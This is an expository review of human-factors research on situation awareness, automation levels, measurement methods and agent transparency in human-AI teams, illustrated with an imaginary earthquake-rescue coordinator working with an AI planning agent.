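# Situation awareness, decision-making and risk-taking in human-AI teams

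## Awareness, decisions and risk in a team with an AI

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one AI agent whose tasks depend on each other. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of steps towards a goal. It may, for example, sort incoming images, draw up a schedule, steer a drone or rewrite a program. Most research on such teams comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in this field study how much people in the team still understand about what is going on, whether they make better decisions with the AI than without it, and how much risk they accept. Most of the terms used in this research are older than today's AI, and some are easy to confuse.

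An imaginary case helps to distinguish them. After an earthquake, a rescue coordinator has divided a damaged town into sectors and must decide for each one whether to send in a crew. An AI agent receives drone images and gas readings, classifies every sector as hazardous or safe, and plans the order in which the crews should search. Over the radio, the coordinator learns things that never reach the agent, for example that one crew has been up all night and that a neighbour heard knocking under the school. Rescuers may die if she sends them into a sector that the agent has wrongly classified as safe, and people under the rubble may die if she holds crews back from one it has wrongly classified as hazardous.

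### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, published the standard definition of situation awareness in 1988. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the field by a committee of the US National Academies, sets out its three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the "elements in the environment" within a limited area and stretch of time. Level 2 is understanding what those elements mean. Level 3 is projecting "their status in the near future".

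At level 1 the coordinator sees that a crack has opened in the school wall and that a crew is working in the next street. At level 2 she understands that the wall could come down on that crew. At level 3 she foresees that an aftershock would also block the only road out, so the crew has to leave before finishing its work. She can fail at any level. People often have every relevant fact on the screen and still miss what the facts mean together.

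The agent is part of her situation, so she needs to know what it is working on, what it will do next and how far she can trust it in these conditions, for instance when smoke hides half the streets from the drones. The National Academies also count a person's awareness of her own state, such as fatigue, among the things a team has to keep track of. When they apply "self-awareness" to an AI, they mean its ability to track its own performance and limits, without implying that it is conscious.

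Two further terms describe teams. Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness that his or her own job requires. Shared situation awareness is the overlap in what members know about the things that more than one of them needs to know. Neither demands that everybody know everything. The crew leader can ignore the drones' battery levels. But if the coordinator knows about the knocking under the school and the agent plans the search without that fact, the shared part has a hole in it, and the plan may put the school last. (Whether a team can be aware as a whole, over and above its members, is a separate dispute.)

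Some critics think the three levels oversimplify an intertwined process, and one called the whole concept of situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) report these criticisms in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews. But all fourteen reviews they examined referred to Endsley's definition, so anyone who wants to compare studies has to start from it.

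### Four kinds of work a machine can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can do for a person into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In the damaged town, pilotless drones that photograph the streets automate the gathering. Software that uses the photographs to apply the label "hazardous" automates the analysis. So an AI that identifies situations takes over the first two stages. An AI that plans, by choosing which sectors crews search and in what order, takes over the third, and one that acts, by dispatching the crews itself, takes over the fourth.

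Designers can automate each stage to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can combine different degrees. The coordinator's system might take photographs fully automatically, propose a plan that she can edit, and leave dispatch to her. Parasuraman and colleagues offered the scheme to guide these choices. The designer first considers how a given type and degree of automation will affect people's performance, and then how reliable the machine is and what consequences its wrong decisions would have. The scheme is based on their claim that automation changes what people do and can give them the new work of coordinating with the machine.

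The stages resemble the levels of awareness, but the stages describe jobs that a machine does, while the levels describe what a person has grasped. When the agent labels a sector hazardous, it has finished the analysis, but the coordinator may still not know whether the hazard is gas that will disperse or a leaning wall that will stay dangerous. Whether people lose awareness when a machine takes over a stage is a contested empirical question.

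Planning also changes what she has to judge. She can check a label against a photograph, but to check a plan she has to project several steps ahead, because each step depends on the earlier ones going as expected. Projection is the most demanding kind of awareness.

### How much the phrase "human-AI team" covers

The National Academies define a human-AI team broadly, as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 54 experiments from 53 papers by how team members depend on each other, whether their roles differ in kind, who leads and how they communicate. Five types account for 42 of the experiments.

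| Type, in Hughes and Habli's terms | Experiments | Members | How they work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | one person, one AI | the AI recommends, the person decides | labelling photographs of dog breeds |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | three or more | different roles, shared leadership | a reconnaissance flight with an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | one person, one AI | back and forth; typically neither can do the whole task alone; one member leads | a hostage search in which the AI flies a drone |
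| Paired equanimity | 4 | one person, one AI | the same role, shared leadership | a video game of car football |
| Group equanimity | 3 | three or more | the same role, shared leadership | a quiz team that has to agree on its answers |

Hughes and Habli warn against assuming that a finding about a person and an AI passing a ball in a video game also holds for a radiologist who reads an AI's recommendation, and it is hard to see why it would. They also point out that much of this literature does not meet the field's own stricter definitions of a human-AI team, which require the AI to have unique capabilities and people to regard it as a teammate. Those definitions exclude 25 of the 54 experiments (46 per cent): all those with an AI assistant, because it is a tool, and both types of experiment in which the person and the AI do the same job.

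If the rescue coordinator receives labels and a proposed plan and then decides, she has an AI assistant. If the agent flies the drones while she monitors it and can take over, her team looks more like the one in the hostage search. A definition that requires only that tasks depend on each other covers both cases, which seems wise, since changing a setting can move the same software from one to the other.

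For their survey, Hughes and Habli searched only for papers from before April 2025 with the exact phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. They therefore missed work on "human-autonomy" teams, and one of them did the coding alone. Even so, they found many more experiments on AI systems that give advice than on agents that direct the work. Thirty-four experiments paired one person with one AI, which had an advising role in 32 and a managing role in two.

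### How researchers measure awareness

Nobody can observe awareness directly. Moens and colleagues counted 38 different tools for measuring it, across at least 477 primary studies. Some are indirect. Eye-tracking, for example, shows where a person looked, which is evidence about level 1 (perception), but it doesn't show whether she understood what she saw. Three of the more direct techniques need explaining.

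The first is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley devised. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the person about the situation at that moment, such as which sectors have crews in them, which crew is in the most danger and which road the fire will reach next. The experimenter then marks the answers against what was happening in the simulation. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the questions need clearly right and wrong answers, and the method detects differences between conditions better when the questions come at random times than when the experimenter saves them for the end. No one can freeze a real road or a real emergency, so the method is limited to simulations. Somebody must also decide in advance what the person ought to know. For example, if an agent has taken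 over the gas readings, a researcher who still asks the coordinator to recite them and one who leaves that question out may reach opposite verdicts on the same team.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), developed by Durso and colleagues, the experimenter asks questions without freezing the task or hiding the displays. Because participants can look up the answers, researchers measure response time as well as accuracy, reasoning that someone who knows exactly where to look is aware in a useful sense. The drawback is that each question adds to the participant's workload, possibly at a busy moment.

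The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, relies on the person's own opinion. After the task she rates ten items, typically from 1 to 7. They fall into three groups: the demands on her attention (D), the supply of attention she had to give (S) and her understanding of the situation (U). The score is

SART = U − (D − S).

An operator's SART score can fall because her workload has risen, even when her awareness has not changed. Suppose her ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply, which gives a score of 15 − (12 − 18) = 21. If the work becomes more hectic and demand rises to 18, while understanding and supply stay the same, her score falls to 15.

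This can do harm because awareness and workload do not always move together. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, tested the relationship with people who operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose. But 30 per cent of the participants showed no correlation between the two on either measure of workload, and another half showed a correlation on only one measure.

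A deeper problem with self-ratings is that people cannot mark themselves down for what they never noticed. A coordinator who has overlooked the leaning wall will still feel well informed. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of measure in a task close to the rescue case. Thirty-one people used a tablet to help a simulated swarm of 20 robots towards a target while marking hazardous ground that the robots could not detect. Each person did two rounds of three tasks, with two freezes and 28 SAGAT questions per task and a SART questionnaire at the end. In the second round, people with higher SAGAT scores tended to get their robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 between score and remaining distance), but SART scores showed no significant relation to that distance. From the first round to the second, people's ratings of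 their own understanding rose for two of the three kinds of hazard, largely because the task felt more familiar, but their overall SAGAT scores did not change significantly.

The sample is small, and Wattearachchi and colleagues concentrated on the second round partly because more of its correlations were significant, so the −0.61 probably overstates the relationship. Moens and colleagues, drawing on much broader evidence, also favour SAGAT. They report that it has the most extensive evidence of validity, despite concerns about usability, and suggest it as current best practice. A claim that an AI "improved awareness" deserves much less confidence when it rests on SART alone.

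Researchers measure awareness as well as results because the two are related but separate. The National Academies cite 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance, but Endsley compiled that list herself, and it doesn't show how many studies found no link. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate association between awareness and task performance. Wattearachchi and colleagues describe a study of pilots in a new fighter aircraft whose awareness improved, but whose missions still went less well than they should have, partly because the pilots had not yet adapted their tactics. With an AI in the team, good results despite poor awareness also become common. A coordinator who approves every step of the AI's plan will get good results as long as the plan is good, however little she understands.

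### Sensitivity and response bias

Counting correct decisions can mislead in another way. Suppose the coordinator has to call each sector hazardous or safe. Her sensitivity is how well she tells the two apart, and her response bias is how readily she says "hazardous". If she calls every sector hazardous, she will never miss a hazard, but her sensitivity is zero because her answer doesn't depend on the sector.

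The distinction comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, and it matters whenever somebody claims that an AI has helped. Say that the coordinator catches more of the real hazards once the agent is there. If she also keeps crews out of many more safe sectors, the agent may only have made her jumpier: her bias has moved and her sensitivity has not. She has become better at the task only if she catches more hazards without a matching rise in false alarms. (In medical papers "sensitivity" usually means just the share of real cases that a test catches, so a doctor could describe the jumpy coordinator as more sensitive. The word has the wider meaning here.)

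The right bias depends on how common hazards are and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A team may be justified in judging places "safe" more readily in a town with many survivors still under the rubble than in a town with none. The agent has its own threshold, set by its developers or its training, perhaps for a different disaster. Reliance, which means acting on the AI's output without replacing it with one's own judgement, can be described in the same two ways. How well a person can tell the agent's right answers from its wrong ones is separate from how readily she accepts its answers.

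### Exposure, attitude and perceived risk

"People take more risks with an AI" can mean at least three things. Risk exposure is how often a person's choices can lead to loss and how large that loss can be. Risk attitude is how much she likes or dislikes a gamble with fixed odds and stakes. Perceived risk is how likely and how bad she thinks a loss would be.

Suppose the coordinator sends crews into more sectors after the agent arrives. Exposure, counted as entries into dangerous ground, has gone up, but her attitude to risk may not have changed. Perhaps the agent has labelled more sectors safe and she believes the labels, so she perceives less risk while being as cautious as before. If the labels are accurate, each entry may be so much less dangerous that total expected harm falls. If they are wrong, she is taking risks she would have refused had she known about them. She may also have become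 willing to accept worse odds because the agent's plan makes the decision feel less like her own.

The count of crews sent is the same in all of these stories. It measures one part of exposure, and a researcher needs more evidence before calling the coordinator bolder. A questionnaire about how dangerous the sectors seemed would measure perceived risk, but would reveal little about what she did. To isolate her attitude to risk, the researcher has to give her the same odds and stakes with and without the AI, and make sure she believes them. This is feasible in a laboratory, with stated probabilities and small sums of money. It is much harder in a rescue, where the odds are unknown and the coordinator makes the choice while the crews bear most of the danger.

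## The case that handing over assessment and planning costs awareness

The oldest and most pessimistic view of human-AI teams holds that people who stop assessing a situation and planning a response also stop knowing what is going on, and then cannot step in when the machine fails. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic statement of this view. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room keep an industrial process within its limits.

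She argued that engineers may automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable and inefficient. They automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. But a plant in trouble probably needs unusual treatment, so the person who takes over should be more skilled and less busy than average. After months of watching, that person is more likely to be rusty, poorly informed and suddenly overloaded.

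The rescue coordinator is in this position if her agent has handled every easy sector for a year. It passes her only the sectors with smoke over the street, contradictory gas readings or a kind of building missing from its training data. She has to judge those without the practice the easy ones would have given her.

Bainbridge also thought that a person supervising a superior machine had "an impossible task". If a computer decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should win when the two disagree. The argument is weaker where the person has information that the machine lacks. The coordinator doesn't have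 to be the better planner to overrule a plan that puts the school last, because she has heard about the knocking and the agent has no record of it.

### How people fall out of the loop

People are out of the loop when they can no longer follow or take over a task because a machine has been doing it. Several mechanisms can cause this, and some work much faster than others.

Monitoring can fail within a single shift. Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Complacency makes this worse, because people who have seen a machine work well for a long time trust it and check it less. Kaber and Endsley (1997) note in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* that complacency usually appears with highly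 reliable machines. If the agent misclassifies one sector in 200 and the coordinator handles 40 sectors a shift, she will meet an error about once every five shifts, and less often as the agent improves.

If people rely on an alarm to catch what they miss, somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit tried to take off with the flaps and slats on the wings wrongly set. Kaber and Endsley report that the crew relied on an automatic warning system, which failed, and that all but one of the people on board died. Forcing people to pay attention does not work well either. Plants used to make operators write down instrument readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can do this without noticing what the numbers are.

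Not all reduced checking is careless. People often automate a task so that they can do something else, and the National Academies describe a "multitasking effect", in which automation both allows and encourages people to turn their attention elsewhere. If the coordinator spends time rechecking a good agent, they have less time for the radio. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and how serious an error would be.

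A person can also watch attentively and still understand less, because judging somebody else's decision takes less mental work than making it. Kaber and Endsley use the term passive information processing for a role in which the operator observes what another controller does and accepts or rejects it, but no longer plans, chooses or acts. Bainbridge explained that experienced operators mostly keep in mind the results of predictions and decisions they have already made about the plant, rather than raw data, and that these take time to build up. Some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but somebody who has to take over at once has no time to do this.

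If the coordinator had drawn up the search order herself, she would have compared the school with the hospital, noticed that one crew could not reach both before dark, and worked out what news would make her swap them. The agent's list gives her the same order, but she has done none of this reasoning, so she has to start the comparison from scratch when an aftershock closes a road.

Automation can also hide the signs that something is going wrong. A control system that keeps correcting for a growing fault will hold the readings steady until it can correct no further. Bainbridge said that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific on which an engine gradually lost power. The autopilot compensated, and the pilot did not realise what was happening until it stopped compensating. The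 jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it just above the ocean. A planning agent can have the same effect even when it works correctly. If it reroutes crews around each blocked street without alerting anyone, the plan on the screen will still look orderly when only one way out of town is left.

Skill decay takes much longer. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. She worried most about the next generation, because the automated systems of 1983 relied on operators who had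 once run their plants by hand, and their successors would never gain that experience.

She recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if managers dismissed that idea, train on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that no one has thought of, so she wanted trainers to teach general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. Later research gives her remedy some support. The National Academies cite experiments that found operators were more engaged when automated tasks included periods of manual work, and other work that found they retained their skills better.

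These mechanisms make a loss of awareness likely, but some of them can also increase it. Bainbridge described a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. In emergencies with the aircraft, they reported planning more, perhaps because the autopilot had freed them to think. An agent that sorts 200 drone images could likewise give the coordinator more time to understand the town, but only measurement can show whether she gains or loses awareness overall.

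### What happened when researchers varied the automation

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published the experiment that most of this literature builds on. People solved navigation problems with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. Endsley and Kiris compared five arrangements, from least to most automated: the person decided alone, the system recommended and the person decided, the system acted if the person agreed, the system acted unless the person vetoed it, and the system acted entirely by itself. Afterwards the system failed, and the participants had to decide without it.

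People with lower awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and both awareness and recovery were broadly worse the more control the system had held. Level 2 awareness (understanding) declined, but level 1 (perception) did not. Workload is unlikely to explain the result, because participants reported similar workloads regardless of the amount of automation. A laboratory session is also too short for skills to decay. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from active to passive processing, which fits this pattern well.

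Their result suggested that people might stay aware if they shared the work with the automation and kept making some of the decisions. Kaber and Endsley tested this with ten levels of automation, which differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the task, generated options, selected one and carried it out. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes that moved across a screen towards a deadline at its centre. They earned points for each box they removed and lost points for each one that got through. There were always too many boxes to remove them all, so the students needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation stopped three times for a minute each. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked SAGAT questions.

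In normal operation, the students dealt with the most boxes when they made the choices and the computer only carried them out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate strategies, and Kaber and Endsley thought that working out a strategy jointly with the computer may have overloaded them. However, students let the most boxes through when they worked entirely by hand, and the number fell as automation increased. The best arrangement therefore depended on whether a designer cared more about getting work done or about not overlooking things. The National Academies conclude from the wider research that intermediate levels of automation improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

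### The lumberjack effect

Individual experiments of this kind are small, and their results conflict. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues therefore combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis, which the National Academies draw on heavily. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over a later stage of the work or did more within the same stage, so an agent that plans the search ranks above one that only labels sectors.

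Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, between that order and each outcome. A value of +1 means the outcome rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means it had no consistent direction. They then averaged the values.

| Outcome | Experiments that measured it | Average correlation with degree of automation |
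|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on the main task after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance, but also with worse recovery after a breakdown and lower awareness. Wickens and his colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Workload also tended to decrease, but not by a statistically significant amount.

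The gain in routine work is well established, but the evidence for the costs is thinner than its frequent citation suggests. Onnasch and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and reported p-values of 0.031 for recovery and 0.049 for awareness. Two-sided tests would double both values, putting them above the customary limit of 0.05, while the routine benefit, at 0.0005, would stay well below it. The correlations also measure how consistently an outcome changed, not by how much, so they can't show how many seconds or errors each step up in automation adds.

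The eleven experiments behind the average for awareness disagree. Five found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no trend and two found that it rose. The two that found a rise both came from Endsley and Kaber, who are not critics of the theory. In one of them, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), awareness rose fairly consistently with automation (+0.60) and recovery after failure showed almost no trend (+0.03). The experiments also measured awareness in different ways. Onnasch and colleagues included direct tests such as SAGAT, but also indirect signs, such as missing a problem or following wrong advice. Somebody who follows wrong advice may have poor awareness, or may understand the situation well but trust the adviser too much.

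Their most practical claim is that harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. If that is right, the coordinator risks a good deal less by letting the agent label the sectors than by letting it decide the order of the search. A plausible reason is that choosing the order herself requires her to combine the labels with everything else she knows, and a finished plan removes that need. The National Academies similarly advise that AI is least likely to leave people out of the loop when it helps them understand events, and most likely to do so when it handles a whole function from gathering data to acting.

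The boundary is a pattern found by comparing a small number of experiments, and Onnasch and colleagues worded it cautiously. Systems that select actions usually analyse the information too, so people who work with them hand over more work in total. The harm could come as much from that amount as from the point at which planning begins. Analysis can also in effect select the action, as when an agent marks a sector "hazardous" and the rules forbid crews to enter hazardous sectors.

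### The dispute over real control rooms

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, and many of the participants were novices who had just learned a simplified task. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that researchers can learn much from it about nuclear power plants. Their theoretical objection, made in an exchange with Kaber, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, not just in degree. On this view, a complex plant's behaviour emerges from the interaction of its parts and is essentially unpredictable. They think researchers should study such settings directly and extract design principles from what they find, rather than try to deduce how people will perform from experiments on levels of automation.

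Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested for the trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Expert operators carried out realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear control room. The study did not find the predicted trade-off, in which more automation improves routine work but worsens results after a failure.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, accepted that the study had found no effect of the degree of automation (the "DOA" of the title) but denied that it had tested the theory. They objected to the kind of automation in the study, the way Jamieson and Skraaning assessed awareness and the lack of a measure of routine performance, and suggested that the study may have had too little statistical power. Three of the four people who signed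 this reply had also written the 2014 meta-analysis and so were defending their own work, but their objections are reasonable. A study that measures only one side of a trade-off cannot show that the trade-off is absent. Few experts have the time to spend days in a simulator, so studies of this kind tend to be small and can easily miss a real effect.

Even if the reply is right that the control-room study was not a proper test, the trade-off remains unproven in control rooms, and a designer who applies it there is extrapolating from the laboratory. Experts might be better protected than students because they have years of experience with the process, colleagues who watch the same plant, written procedures, alarms and regular simulator training. Bainbridge asked for much of this. On this reading, Jamieson and Skraaning studied people whose employers had already paid to keep them capable.

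A modest form of the pessimistic view still holds. Handing over work can reduce understanding even when people still see all the facts, and it can slow their recovery. The danger is probably greatest for someone with little independent knowledge of the task who has to take over suddenly from a system that both analyses and chooses. But the lumberjack effect does not hold as a general law that every step of automation improves routine performance and reduces awareness, because the average trend is too weak and there are too many exceptions. The rescue coordinator is somewhere between the student and the reactor crew. She is a professional, but no two disasters are alike, and she may face a large one only a few times in her career.

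### Endsley's ironies of artificial intelligence

All these experiments used conventional automation or simple expert systems. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that systems that learn from data have every problem Bainbridge described, plus new ones. She starts from the "automation conundrum": the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She counts longer sequences of tasks as more automation, so the conundrum applies more strongly to an agent that plans and carries out twenty steps than to one that labels an image.

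The conundrum concerns people's ability to take over and doesn't imply that better machines make teams less safe. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 sectors and the coordinator catches half of them, so five get through. A better agent makes only four errors, and the coordinator, now less alert, catches one, so three get through. The crews are safer even though she is less aware. The outcome would be different if the remaining errors were the most dangerous, which is what supporters of the lumberjack effect fear.

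Endsley's argument about learning systems rests largely on mental models, people's ideas of how a machine works and what it will do next. Conventional automation is often hard to understand, but somebody wrote its rules and can explain them. A system trained on data has no such list of rules, and even its developers may not know which features of a scene it depends on. Users have to infer its limits from experience, and they often get them wrong. The system may also change as it learns, making an accurate mental model misleading. Many systems learn nothing between updates, so for them this problem arises with each new version. The coordinator might have learned that her agent is poor at judging brick buildings, and keep correcting for that weakness after an update has replaced it with a different one.

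People also lose the habits that usually protect them. Someone who knows that she has lost track will slow down and look for more information. But people judge their own awareness poorly. In Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies, their ratings had very little correlation with objective measures. In a study of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues (2023), which Endsley also cites, 46 per cent believed that the car's Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported more complacency and 21 per cent reported relying on it too much. These reports can all be accurate, because Endsley suggests that awareness becomes more variable, improving when drivers use their spare attention to look around and worsening when their minds wander. Drivers get into trouble because they cannot tell which state they are in.

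A fluent answer from an AI can also make information harder to judge. People normally consider the information's source, its age and whether it conflicts with anything else, but the answer can hide all three and mix accurate parts with invented ones. The coordinator can see that a drone photograph is blurred, but she can't tell from the sentence "the east wing is stable" whether the evidence behind it is poor. Endsley adds that people tend to start from a recommendation and then look for evidence for or against it, so a hidden bias in the AI can become their own. This is close to automation bias, which concerns the quality of decisions as much as awareness.

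Parts of the case are dated. One of her five ironies is that AI is "still not that intelligent", and her examples come from the ChatGPT of early 2023, including a test in which it produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. Failure rates from that period are weak evidence about current systems. But most of the argument does not depend on the AI performing poorly. Opacity, misplaced confidence and lost practice would matter as much with a system that rarely fails, and the conundrum implies that they would matter more.

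The larger weakness is that Endsley mainly extrapolates. Her evidence that people lose awareness comes mostly from older automation, and her evidence about AI mostly shows that it is opaque and that people misjudge it. To test whether the findings on older automation apply to AI, researchers would have to compare a learning system with a conventional one that does the same share of the work and fails equally often, and measure users' awareness and recovery from failures in both groups. To measure skill decay, they would have to follow people for months. Endsley writes that there has been relatively little research on how AI affects the skills people need.

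More recent work has not closed that gap. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis of cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises, probably the most common job of this kind in the world. Vasta and Biondi describe the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload with the automation on, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Findings on how often drivers look away from the road also conflicted. Comparing automated with manual driving also can't show whether a system that learns is worse than one that follows fixed rules. Johnson (2025), in a paper on worker-centred industry, cites the 2014 meta-analysis for "clear trade-offs" between routine performance and awareness, a firmer claim than the figures in that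 meta-analysis support.

Endsley's practical proposal does not depend on settling the argument. She wants organisations to test the person and the AI together in realistic conditions before deployment, and to measure awareness as well as output. The tests would have to include situations that the AI handles badly, to see whether people notice. Because the AI changes, organisations would also have to repeat the tests with human users before deploying each new version.

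## The case that a transparent AI keeps people aware

Perhaps people lose track of automated work because machines show them so little of it. If the autopilot that compensated for a Boeing 747's failing engine had also displayed how much correction it was applying, the pilot might have noticed the problem long before the stall. On this view, awareness depends on what an AI shows as well as on how much of the work it does. Researchers call an AI agent transparent if its user can see, while it works, what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. The rescue coordinator can leave the planning to her agent if it is transparent.

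If transparency keeps people aware, designers do not have to choose between a capable agent and a well-informed person. But a display can make people feel well informed whether it is informative or merely convincing. The evidence therefore has to show that people understand more, or at least catch more of the agent's mistakes.

### Transparency and explanation

In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, a talk in Brussels, Endsley distinguishes transparency from explanation by the time each refers to, though many people use the two words interchangeably. Transparency is "current and prospective" and supports awareness directly. Explanation is mostly retrospective and helps people build a mental model of the AI.

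An agent is being transparent when, for example, its screen shows at noon that crew 3 will go to the hospital next and should be out before dark. If the coordinator asks that evening why the agent sent crew 3 there, the answer is an explanation. It comes too late to change what crew 3 did that afternoon, but it may help her predict what the agent will do tomorrow.

The National Academies expect decisions under time pressure to depend mainly on the live display, because few people can absorb a long explanation in an emergency. When there is time to study a plan before approving it, an explanation can help with the decision itself. They also report a contrary view from Miller (2021), who thinks people in demanding military settings will be too busy to review an AI's performance as it happens, so they need the information in briefings beforehand or debriefings afterwards.

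Endsley divides what people need to know into taskwork, the agent and teamwork. Taskwork is the job itself, such as which sectors the crews have searched, where gas is collecting and which roads are open. The National Academies combine several earlier lists of what people need to know about the agent: its goals, its progress, the data it is using, how well it can cope with present conditions, how it might go wrong and what it will do next. Teamwork covers who is doing what and whether each member is in a fit state to do it. Nobody is tracking how long each crew has been awake if the coordinator leaves that to the agent and the agent has no such data.

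People also need to know how certain the AI's output is, but a single confidence figure can hide what the AI is unsure about. The agent may have only a blurred photograph of a wall. Even if the photograph is sharp, the agent may be unsure whether a dark line is a crack or a shadow. It may be sure of the crack but not of whether the wall will last until evening, or sure of both and still unsure whether sending a crew is the best choice. "80 per cent confident" could refer to any of these doubts, and the coordinator would respond differently to each. She could send another drone to get a sharper photograph, but a photograph taken now can't show what condition the wall will be in this evening.

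### A model of what an agent should show

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) turned these needs into a model for designers. Its three levels of information correspond roughly to perceiving, understanding and projecting.

Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. The coordinator would see that the agent is trying to reach as many survivors as possible before dark, that crew 3 is on its way to the hospital, and that the school comes last.

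Level 2 is the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. She would see that the hospital comes first because it had the most people inside, that only crew 3 has cutting equipment, and that the school comes last because the agent has no report of survivors there. She has heard about the knocking, so she can now see what is wrong with the plan, whereas at level 1 she could see only that she disagreed with it.

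Level 3 is what the agent projects, including the likely consequences, the chances of success or failure, and the uncertainty. The screen might show that crew 3 will probably finish at the hospital by five o'clock but could take until seven, when it will be too dark to start on the school.

In Endsley's theory each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues allow a display to skip a level. Someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. They also expected extra information to increase workload, so they recommended simple graphics to limit the increase. In one design they describe, the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon it could reach a target, and the icon's opacity shows how well its equipment suits the job. An operator can quickly see why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle.

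A good display should lower people's trust in an unreliable agent, so the model does not predict that transparency will raise trust. Chen and colleagues therefore judge a display by how people respond to good and bad suggestions. Accepting a good suggestion is proper use, and overriding it is disuse. Accepting a bad one is misuse, and overriding it is a correct rejection if the person replaces it with something better. This condition matters more for plans than for labels. If a sector is wrongly labelled safe, the only other label is hazardous, but someone who rejects a bad search order can easily draw up another bad one.

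Even an accurate display can steer people. Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays present outcomes as chances of success, because people tend to take bigger gambles when they think in terms of losses. A 70 per cent chance of reaching everyone before dark is the same forecast as a 30 per cent chance of leaving someone behind, but the coordinator might approve the plan in only one of those forms, even though neither makes her more aware of the situation than the other.

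In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) propose a related framework that starts with what a person needs to know for a particular job. It sorts explanations into three levels, covering what the AI did, why it did it, and what it will do next. The last level also includes what would have to change for the AI to produce a different result. The coordinator could ask what would put the school at the top of the list and learn that a report of survivors would do it, which is the information she has. Sanneman and Shah warn that irrelevant or excessive information can confuse and overload people. They propose testing explanations with SAGAT questions about the AI's behaviour, which is a stricter test than asking whether people liked the explanation.

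### Experiments with advice and plans

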